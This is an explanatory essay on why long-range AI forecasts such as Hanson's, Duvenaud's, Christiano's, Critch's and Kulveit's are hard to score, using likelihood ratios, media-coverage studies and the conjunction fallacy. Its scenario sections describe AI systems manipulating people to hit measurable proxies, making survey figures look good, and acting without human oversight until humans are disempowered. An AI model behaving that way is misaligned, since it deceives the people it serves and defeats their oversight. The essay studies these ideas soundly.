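A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) makes such forecasts about an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain and build a computer model that processes signals as that brain does. They could then copy it, speed it up and rent it out as a worker. Hanson assumes little regulation, and competition among huge numbers of ems and firms shapes most of the future he describes. In that future, humans lose almost all their jobs soon after ems become cheap, but no single decision settles who controls the outcome.

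Hanson told Klein, in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, that the book analyses what the world would look like if ems were the first kind of cheap human-level AI. If another kind comes first, the book's forecasts don't apply. They would be wrong only if ems came first and the resulting world differed from the one in the book.

In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 5% whether or not they held. If both figures are exact and the book is useless when the assumptions fail, the chance that the assumptions hold is 0.05 / 0.30, or about one in six. Even if they held, he did not expect to get everything right. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, mentions that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

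In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised the unconditional figure from 5% to 80% because he no longer thought ems had to arrive first. If ordinary software improves gradually, it will still be worse than human minds at many jobs when ems appear, and ems can take those jobs. Hanson thinks the book would be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. The main threat to his forecast is an idea he calls "pretty crazy", that one team will have a sudden insight and build a system that outperforms everyone else's at nearly everything. His 80% therefore depends partly on his belief that AI will not have that kind of decisive moment.

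Hanson offered to bet on the book at even odds. His claim is that within the first D doublings of the economy after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when ems earn more than X% of world income, and the book will be a useful guide during that period. He gave no values for D and X and did not say who would judge whether the book was useful. Counting in doublings of the economy is a sensible way to date events that follow a breakthrough of unknown date. But if ems never become that cheap, the count never starts, and Hanson would never have to admit that he had lost.

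Other forecasters doubt that ems will come first. Hanson has a separate bet with Matthew Barnett on whether ems will arrive before AGI that people build from scratch. Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus about it in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in October 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. If they are right, nobody will be able to score the book in its original form, however good its reasoning. Its argument can still be useful to readers who reject the forecast. One commented under Hanson's post that his exact mechanism was unlikely, but that they often thought about its economics when trying to imagine a world with abundant language models.

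In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson suggests splitting the work of conditional forecasting. Authors would define many scenarios and apply standard theory to each, while betting markets would estimate which technologies were likely to arrive and when. This could work for ems, because people could probably agree on whether ems had arrived. It would work much less well for Christiano's post, because it would be hard to settle a bet on whether humanity had failed to solve intent alignment.

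### David Duvenaud's 70–80%

Authors who leave probabilities out of a text sometimes state them elsewhere. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%.

Duvenaud used "doom" to mean that by 2100 he could see that the world had lost almost everything he values, and that whatever was directing civilisation would not produce anything valuable either. People might not literally be dead; in his example, they have had to become crude digital copies of themselves that nobody ever runs.

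Duvenaud's 70–80% includes futures with a decisive moment, so it is not his probability of gradual disempowerment. Wiblin had asked how he would divide the risk between a sudden and a gradual loss of control, and Duvenaud answered with one number. He had already said that, in the future he considers most likely, humanity goes some way towards gradual disempowerment and then either fails to align its AI systems or suffers a much faster takeover. He did not say how much of the 70–80% comes from futures with a decisive moment. The estimate is his own, and his co-authors may not share it.

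Much of Duvenaud's figure depends on his values. He expects competition will probably replace humans with something better at competing, and he counts that as doom even if the replacements are fairly interesting. Wiblin asked what the probability would be if Duvenaud thought a future full of such beings was good. Duvenaud lowered it to 5–10%, his estimate of the chance that one stable power takes control and gets its values mostly wrong. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen by 2100 and still give probabilities as different as 75% and 7%. A scorer would have to choose between their values before calculating a Brier score.

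The year 2100 is a deadline, but there are no earlier dates at which to check progress. Duvenaud expects life to improve for the average person in the short run, as goods and services become cheaper and better, and this comfortable period could be long. He expects the frightening part to come after the economy has doubled so many times that people must compete with machines for basics such as land or power. Widespread prosperity in 2050 would therefore be only weak evidence against his view.

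Duvenaud agrees that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very vague. To test one, he says, researchers would have to define what it means for a group to want something, and consider what would have happened in other circumstances. One of his co-authors, Metaculus chief executive Deger Turan, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud is also helping to train a language model only on text from before 1930. Researchers would use the model to estimate the probability of various headlines from 1940, and improve their method until the estimates fitted the real headlines well. They would then use the same method with a current model to predict headlines from 2035, without having to decide in advance which statistic will matter.

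### Scoring old futurism afterwards

Researchers have also tried to supply, decades later, the probabilities and dates that an author left out. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) examines Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale from "bingo" to "what were they thinking?" About 45% of the items received an average rating of at least "okay", the threshold for counting as accurate.

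All 100 items had the same deadline, which made the experts' work much easier. Their scale included "not yet", for a prediction that had not come true but still might. Under the pass mark, that rating counted as a failure. Without the deadline, those predictions would have stayed open. The experts also rated the vague items, and disagreed most about them. They largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to people's homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

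Muehlhauser had to work out the probabilities from the text. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each item was very likely, and that they themselves would "probably agree" with 90–95% of these estimates. That could mean they expected 90–95 of the items to come true, or only that they considered 90–95 of them fairly likely. To decide, Muehlhauser used a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which the book describes as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one are a probability of about 83%, so every item on the main list should be above that.

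On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were very overconfident. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have given them a score of 0.25, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. But Muehlhauser admits that he may have misread them, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same items, so he had nothing to compare their forecasts with.

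The list of inventions takes up only a few pages of *The Year 2000*. Most of the book consists of "surprise-free projections" and variations on them, which describe how politics and society might develop if current trends continued. This is the part of the book that most resembles *What failure looks like* or *Gradual Disempowerment*. Muehlhauser did not score it because Kahn and Wiener had warned that a surprise-free projection could be the most probable of a thousand possibilities and still be very improbable.

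In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a broader test that he commissioned from Arb Research. Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, found hundreds of predictions, and scored them with help from contractors. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's successes were much less obvious in advance than Clarke's.

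The three writers rarely wrote with scoring in mind. Karnofsky says many of Clarke's predictions are hard to interpret, and Heinlein contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it. None of the three gave probabilities, and Karnofsky did not ask Arb to guess them. Dates were easier to add, and Arb's data file has one column for the year each prediction was about and another for an "imputed" year, which the scorers supplied.

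Karnofsky concluded that the record was "fine", and he had an interest in the result because he was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. Luu judged a different group of futurists much more harshly. The best of those he could score was right 10% of the time, and he found John Naisbitt's predictions and most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to score. Others had cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions to support a claim that he was 86% accurate. Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7%. Since both sides used the same predictions, they must have had very different standards for what counts as coming true.

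Scorers can disagree about how many predictions a text contains. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked language models to find the technological predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 across runs, and the later o1 model found between 12 and 17. Arb's people had found 14. Newer models may be more consistent, but the counts differed partly because related statements can be treated as one prediction or several. Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for such texts, and doesn't know whether his method would work on implicit predictions, of which Christiano's and Duvenaud's accounts contain many.

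### Writing the questions in advance

People can agree on dates and sources more easily before they know the outcome. Researchers once compiled a long list of questions about AI for Open Philanthropy. Among the most important ones, they marked which would suit a forecasting tournament and which would take unreasonable effort to resolve, and they called the boundary "fairly arbitrary". A website with rigorous rules, like Metaculus, could use fewer of the questions than a more relaxed one like Manifold Markets.

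For many questions the compilers relied on a "resolution council", a panel that would judge the outcome when the time came. Albright's eight experts judged the forecasts in *The Year 2000* in much the same way, although they had not been appointed when the book was published in 1967. A council makes vague questions usable, but forecasters then have to predict what its members will think as well as what will happen.

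The compilers did not favour stories with a climax when they labelled the questions. They judged that a tournament could handle questions about the share of GDP that will go to salaries and the share of all working hours that people will spend overseeing AI, with dates as late as 2100. But they marked as unresolvable a question about how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first AI training run of a given size. Wages and working hours change gradually, but statistical offices already measure them. Nobody can observe how large the risk from a training run was, even after the run is over.

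Forecasters now work on some of these slower changes. Metaculus runs a tournament on how AI will affect jobs, and *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) describes its conditional questions, such as what would happen to employment if AI made no further progress. The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, about whether the US economy will still be normal in February 2029. Mantic's *Will the US economy still be normal* lists the conditions. For example, US GDP must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category in the official labour statistics may have lost half its jobs. Mantic gives probabilities between 71% and 87% for seven of the conditions.

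DeBoer tied the word "normal" to thresholds, a date and official statistics, even though it is about as vague as any word in Christiano's post. He could do this partly because he was predicting that no large changes would happen within three years. To do the same, Christiano would have to say how large the changes will be and roughly when they will come, and he may not know.

### Claims about where a process leads

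An author can reasonably claim to know where a process is heading without giving a date. Someone who puts an ice cube on a kitchen table can be sure that it will melt without knowing when. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson similarly describes the settled state of the em economy and not the transition to it because, he told Fitch, the settled state should be easier to understand. Duvenaud also argues for an outcome without dating it. He thinks competition eventually forces every kind of creature to change beyond recognition or die out, and he sees no reason why humans should be an exception.

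Luu's review partly supports this defence. The predictions that impressed him most include those of Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft leaders in the 1990s. He considers their timing too vague to score but their vision of the future uncannily accurate. For instance, they understood that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system. He also thinks that Naisbitt, whom he could not score at all, was probably better on the big picture than almost all the other futurists on his list. A scorer who dropped every undated claim would have excluded some of the best predictions. However, Luu admits that he chose the more successful predictors from memory, and people are much more likely to remember vague predictions that came true than those that did not.

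The comparison with ice also leaves out forces that push the other way. Christiano expects people to keep repairing their measures for a time, and Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument against humans living indefinitely on a small share of the machines' wealth. If such forces are strong enough, the outcome might never arrive even if the tendency is real. Timing also matters to anyone acting on the claim, since a loss of control that takes ten years calls for different responses from one that takes three hundred.

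An author who cannot name a year can still predict a difference between cases. If Christiano is right about the police, forces that hand more decisions to AI should show a wider gap between recorded crime and the crime people report in surveys than similar forces that use AI less. Researchers could test this at any time, but Christiano would first have to say how large a gap a given amount of automation should produce.

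## Causes spread over many actors

Even when an outcome is decades away, people can check whether its proposed causes are already at work. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group each describe a chain of causes in which many people and organisations make decisions that suit them at the time, and together these decisions leave humans with less and less control. No single company, government or AI system does the damage. Readers can work out from the steps of each argument what would count as evidence for it, and why that evidence is likely to be weak.

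### When measurable goals win

Part I of *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, someone can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't rely on it to help Bob decide whether he should, because that depends on whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants.

Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with measurable goals than with others. People will try to use it for goals that are harder to measure by choosing measurable proxies for what they care about. Profit, for instance, can be a proxy for the value a company provides to its customers. A company can raise its profits by making better products, but also by manipulating its customers and capturing its regulators. As AI systems search through more strategies,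 Christiano expects manipulation to become the main source of profit.

For a while people notice such problems, choose better proxies and ban particular abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complex for anyone to repair by reasoning about it, so people give the work to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable. Millions of systems with simple goals resist any large attempt at reform. A country could slow down, but it would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

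The whole argument depends on AI staying much better at measurable goals than at helping people with goals that are hard to measure. If researchers solve intent alignment, the argument fails at this first step.

### Companies that stop waiting for people

Critch puts more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the "production web" scenario begins when several technology companies sell software that can manage a firm's staff and finances. Firms that use it make deals faster and the others start to fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities then trade more and more with one another. Together they can soon make everything they need without outside input.

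People lose oversight of these firms for ordinary reasons. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Courts judge monopolies by whether consumers suffer, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. In another version, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In both versions, the firms eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

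Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who leads. In the production web, competition removes slower producers, so shutting down or repairing one firm's AI would not stop the process.

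Readers asked Critch why AI systems that serve a firm's owners would help to destroy the owners' food and water. He described a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the executive's decisions. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It obeys, and its decisions gradually suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop. Critch's story therefore depends on a failure of bargaining as well as capable AI, and an enforceable agreement between firms or governments would prevent the harm.

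Critch later gave both a probability and dates for a future without a decisive moment. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives an additional 50% chance, beyond other risks, that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expects the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. Extinction would be unmistakable, but it would leave nobody to score the forecast, so a scorer would have to use an earlier step. Critch mentions a suitable one, the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people.

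### Systems that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But these systems also need people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and pass on ideas. The group thinks people underestimate how much this need protects them, because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do all of these jobs, people lose that protection.

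Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and consumers get most of their money by working. Firms that insist on close human oversight of their AI would lose business to firms that do not. AI systems are cheap to copy, and governments tax and regulate human workers far more heavily than AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which speeds up their replacement.

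The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could thrive even if it were disastrous for people.

For states, Kulveit's group points to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. AI could put every government in that position, and could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. The oil states are evidence for the link between taxes and responsiveness, but they still need human officials and security forces, so they can't show what happens when a government doesn't need people at all.

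Kulveit's group thinks that relying on one system to correct another could backfire. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Losing influence in one area would then make it harder for people to keep it in the others.

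### Would the owners let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson agrees that people could stop earning wages. But people would still own the companies, so workers' former income would go to human shareholders. If AI systems earned wages too, competition from copies of themselves could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The shareholders' spending would also keep culture roughly in line with what people want. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among fewer people, but doesn't expect humans to lose it altogether.

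Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were aligned, meaning the systems did what people intended. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

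Kulveit answered in the comments that shares and taxes have value only if a state enforces them, so Davidson's solution makes people more dependent on the state. Davidson asked why this would be worse than today, when the state already protects everyone's property. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the paper replied that someone who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

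Kulveit also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is used. One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The reader thought a closer parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering. If that is right, even a standard example of gradual loss of power includes several events that could count as decisive.

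Another co-author of the paper complained that Davidson had looked at the economy in isolation and ignored how losses reinforce one another. Davidson replied that the three systems start good, so it was unclear why they would not help keep one another good. I think this is his hardest question to answer, because feedback can amplify a change in either direction. Predicting the direction requires knowing how strong the effects are, and Kulveit's group mostly describes which way they push. Davidson did accept that ordinary economic competition could make people more willing to hand decisions to AI, even if they had not lost their money first.

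Both sides expect workers to receive a much smaller share of national income, but they disagree about whether the machines' owners will still decide what the machines do. A fall in workers' share would therefore not settle their argument.

### No finish line, and too many explanations

Scoring a forecast requires knowing when the predicted event has happened. In Critch's story, even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Christiano expects educated people to have reasonable arguments about whether the goals of AI systems are really worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for future research. Until someone identifies those thresholds, people who forecast disempowerment and people who doubt it can both go on claiming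 to be right.

The trends in these accounts also have other possible causes. Kulveit's group suggests the complexity of legislation as a sign that citizens are losing touch with their government. Laws could become more complex because AI systems draft them or because governments regulate more. Workers' share of income could fall because of AI, weaker unions or a few dominant companies. Christiano admits that in the short term, the forces he describes do not look very different from corporate lobbying.

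Critch's approach makes this problem worse in one respect. His process does not depend on who carries out each step, so almost any order of events is compatible with it. The best evidence against him would be a case in which competition did not decide the outcome, such as a large economy that kept people in charge of its companies for many years without losing trade to countries with looser rules.

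### What rivals expect in common

Two accounts are harder to choose between when they agree about the next few years. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the two teams and Carlini set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

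| What both teams expect or think possible | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is mostly a tool and spreads through the economy fairly gradually | The *AI 2027* team thinks AI may stop being "normal" somewhat before the first strong AGI |
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
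| AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | The *AI 2027* team thinks such flaws will probably be gone within ten years, and the others expect it to take much longer |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive before 2029, and the world in early 2029 looks basically as it did in 2025 | The *AI 2027* team only barely agrees, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
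| AI is at least as important as the internet | The *AI 2027* team expects AI that is more important than any earlier technology to follow very quickly |

The last six of the statement's eleven points are mostly about policy. For example, both teams want independent auditors to test AI systems, and neither would let current AI control critical systems by itself. They also expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. If events contradict one of these shared expectations, both teams will have been wrong, so readers will have no new reason to prefer either.

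The two teams do at least disagree about a later development, recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes this as the AI Futures Project's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The project expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and to lead to a huge jump in what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit it, but they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs.

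No comparable event separates gradual disempowerment from normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady growth as companies adopt AI, and Kulveit's group thinks growth and apparent prosperity could hide a loss of influence. In a simplified model the group uses as an illustration, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages in 2030 would therefore not show whether people were on their way to losing control.

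### How much a weak indicator is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a reader thinks gradual disempowerment and normal technology are equally likely. An indicator has a 60% chance of rising if the disempowerment view is right and a 50% chance if the normal technology view is right. If it rises, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and the reader's belief in disempowerment goes from 50% to about 55%. A belief of 90% requires odds of 9 to 1. Since 1.2¹² is about 8.9, twelve such independent indicators would all have to rise to bring the reader to about 90%.

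By contrast, a single event might have an 80% chance under one view and a 4% chance under the other, a likelihood ratio of 20. If it happens, the reader's confidence in the first view rises from 50% to 95% in one step.

Even the figure of twelve is too optimistic, because it assumes that every indicator rises. If the disempowerment view is right, each one still has a 40% chance of not rising, and the chance that all twelve rise is only about 0.2%. An indicator that does not rise has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which pushes the reader's belief back down. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the average progress per indicator is

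0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

The reader needs a total of ln(9), or about 2.2. Dividing 2.2 by 0.020 gives about 110 indicators.

| What the reader observes | Odds in favour of disempowerment | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 indicator, which rises | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 10 indicators, of which 6 rise | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 12 indicators, all of which rise | 8.9 to 1 | 90% |
| 110 indicators, of which 66 rise | 9.2 to 1 | 90% |
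| 1 event with a likelihood ratio of 20 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Finding 110 independent indicators would be very hard. If AI suddenly became much cheaper, companies would use it for more decisions, more people would read its writing, and governments would use it in more offices. Because these three changes would have a single cause, they should count for little more than one piece of evidence. The percentages here are invented, and a well-chosen indicator could have a ratio much higher than 1.2. Still, the example shows why a scorer might follow an account like Kulveit's for years and learn very little, while one dramatic event could nearly settle a question about *AI 2027*.

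### When good figures are a bad sign

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* poses an extra difficulty, because he expects official figures to look good while life gets worse. One of his examples of an easily measured goal is raising people's reported life satisfaction, which is different from helping them live well. In his scenario, appearing prosperous is itself one of the goals the system pursues.

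Suppose a forecasting website asks whether life in the United States will be worse in 2040 than in 2025. To make the question scorable, the site will resolve it as yes if average life satisfaction in a survey falls. A reader who believes Christiano says 80%, and a critic says 20%. The average rises because AI systems have become good at getting people to give cheerful answers, so the question resolves as no even though Christiano was right. The reader who believed him gets a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the critic's 0.04.

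A more careful believer would read the rules and forecast that the survey average will rise. This forecast would score well, but the critic would make the same one for a different reason. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so the result would not show which of them understands the world better. The same would be true of any indicator that powerful systems have learned to improve directly.

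One remedy is to compare two measures when people have a reason to distort only one of them, as with recorded crime and crime surveys. This would stop working if a government began to reward police forces for good survey results, because the forces and their AI systems would then have a reason to influence the survey as well.

In Kulveit's account, official figures can be accurate and still mislead. GDP measures how much an economy produces, not who decides what it produces, so an economy could grow strongly while spending most of its effort on computing facilities for purposes no human cared about. The harsher version of the account would be easier to detect, because AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and researchers could compare those prices with ordinary incomes. But by the time the gap was clear, people might have lost most of their power to respond.

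### Measuring influence more directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators that track human influence more closely than GDP does. Each would need a definition that statisticians in different countries could apply consistently, and most could change for harmless reasons.

| Proposed indicator | Why it would be hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Someone must decide how much of a company's output is due to its AI |
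| The share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A manager may approve a recommendation without being able to judge it |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | The systems may be buying exactly what their owners want |
| The share of popular content created mainly by AI | People may still be choosing what to read and watch |
| The role of AI in courts, policy and security | AI may help officials to carry out what voters asked for |

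The paper proposes these measurements without carrying them out, and says that people lack an external standard for judging how well a whole economy or state serves human interests. The Asterisk statement has a more limited aim. In November 2025 it announced work on metrics that would show early on whether the world was heading for *AI 2027* or for normal technology.

A count of delegated decisions would be the most direct of the proposed indicators, but it would be ambiguous. If AI recommends most of a company's investments and its managers accept nearly all of them, the managers may be saving time on decisions they understand, or they may be unable to evaluate them. Kulveit's group considers how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence an open research question. One possible test would be to mix a few clearly bad recommendations in with the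 real ones and see how many the managers reject. If they rejected fewer each year while the company's profits rose, that would be better evidence of a loss of control than the number of decisions they had delegated.

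## Headlines and advocacy

Even a good indicator is useless if nobody checks it, and people seem to check mostly texts they have heard of. Harris graded *Situational Awareness* because it had influenced him and many others. His explanation suggests that a text first gets readers, who argue about it, and eventually one of them decides it is worth grading. If a climax helps a text get readers, accounts without one could go ungraded even when they contain checkable claims.

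The first step of this path is the most speculative. Researchers have shown that journalists prefer some kinds of events to others and that people find detailed stories persuasive. But they studied foreign crises, natural disasters and the Cold War, not predictions about AI.

### Events that fit between two newspapers

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) lists twelve factors that affect whether an event becomes news. The first is "frequency", the time an event takes to unfold and acquire a meaning. A murder begins and ends between two issues of a daily newspaper, so the paper can report it in full. A dam takes years to build, so newspapers ignore the construction and report the opening ceremony. Galtung and Ruge write that a long process will go unrecorded "unless it reaches some kind of dramatic climax".

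In headlines and advocacy, "climax" has a weaker sense than the one that separates *AI 2027* from *Gradual Disempowerment*. It means an event that reporters can attend on a particular day, such as the opening of a dam, even if the event doesn't settle who controls the water. Many futures without a decisive moment contain plenty of such events. In Laine's story, the United States and China fire on each other's factories on Mars, which would be front-page news even though it decides nothing about human control.

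Galtung and Ruge also expect newspapers to prefer events that are negative, have one clear meaning and result from the actions of particular people. One of their five explanations for the last preference is that a reporter can write about a person after a single interview, but needs many interviews and a lot of data to write about a social structure. Critch's production web would be difficult to report on, since his main point is that the process continues whoever carries out each step.

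Galtung and Ruge admit that eight of their factors are only common-sense psychology and that they had no observations of journalists at work. They tested some of their hypotheses on four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. *International News*, a later critique in the journal that published their paper, called most attempts to test the theory far from satisfactory and warned that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove.

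The frequency argument also applies mainly to daily newspapers. Galtung and Ruge expect weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks to cover some of the slow trends that dailies neglect. People who grade AI scenarios work at that slower pace. The *AI 2027* team waited ten months before its first grading, and Taylor's collection of predictions comes out once a year.

### Volcanoes and food shortages

Disasters provide better evidence, because researchers can count the deaths and compare them with the coverage. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of American evening news broadcasts from two days before each disaster to forty days after, looking for stories that named the country and the type of disaster. The networks had covered about one disaster in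 ten.

Eisensee and Strömberg then estimated how the chance of coverage depended on the type of disaster, holding constant the numbers of people killed and otherwise affected, the country, the year and the month. From this they calculated how many people would have to die in each type of disaster to bring the same chance of coverage as one death in a volcanic disaster.

| Disaster | Share covered on US television | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share that received US relief |
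|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | About 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The figure for food shortages is the famous one, and also the least reliable. The data include only 38 food shortages, and 3% of 38 is about one, so the estimate rests on roughly one food shortage that reached the evening news. In the model, the chance of coverage rises by about 0.06 for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths. The standard error for food shortages is 0.10. Moving the estimate by one standard error therefore multiplies or divides the ratio by

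e^(0.10 / 0.06) ≈ 5

The true ratio could easily be 8,000 or 200,000. The drought figure is safer to quote because it comes from 326 disasters, though Eisensee and Strömberg's introduction confusingly gives a ratio of 40,000 for droughts.

Slowness may explain much, but not all, of why some disasters get less coverage. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, wrote that in slow disasters "there are fewer spectacular events to report on". But floods can arrive within hours and still need hundreds of times as many deaths as volcanoes to get the same coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern in 135 million articles from 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted a lot of foreign coverage, while droughts, extreme temperatures and floods attracted less.

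Coverage also affected what officials did. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India, around the time a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims received no US relief. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

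To check that this was more than coincidence, Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games and other big stories that crowd disasters out of the news. They estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by nearly 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 25, for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

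Disasters could also get officials' attention without television. Droughts received US relief slightly more often than volcanic disasters, although the networks covered only 4% of droughts. The droughts were much deadlier on average, and American diplomats in the affected countries could see this firsthand. If AI forecasts work the same way, a lack of headlines should affect casual readers most and people whose job is to follow slow changes least. Because few people so far have the job of grading AI scenarios, a scenario's fame matters more.

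### Why a chain of events seems likely

A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

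The invasion and suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both includes the suspension. But the forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.) They made the same mistake about oil, giving a 30% drop in American consumption a 0.22% chance and the same drop combined with a dramatic price rise a 0.36% chance.

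Tversky and Kahneman think that people start with an easier question, which is how likely the outcome would be if the cause had already happened. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, so the forecasters started with a high probability for the pair and did not lower it enough to account for the chance of no invasion.

The same habit would make *AI 2027* look more probable than it is. Ten steps of 80% each still give only about 11% for the whole story, but a reader who finds every step convincing may come away believing all of it. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose that humans could lose influence by any of ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is

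1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

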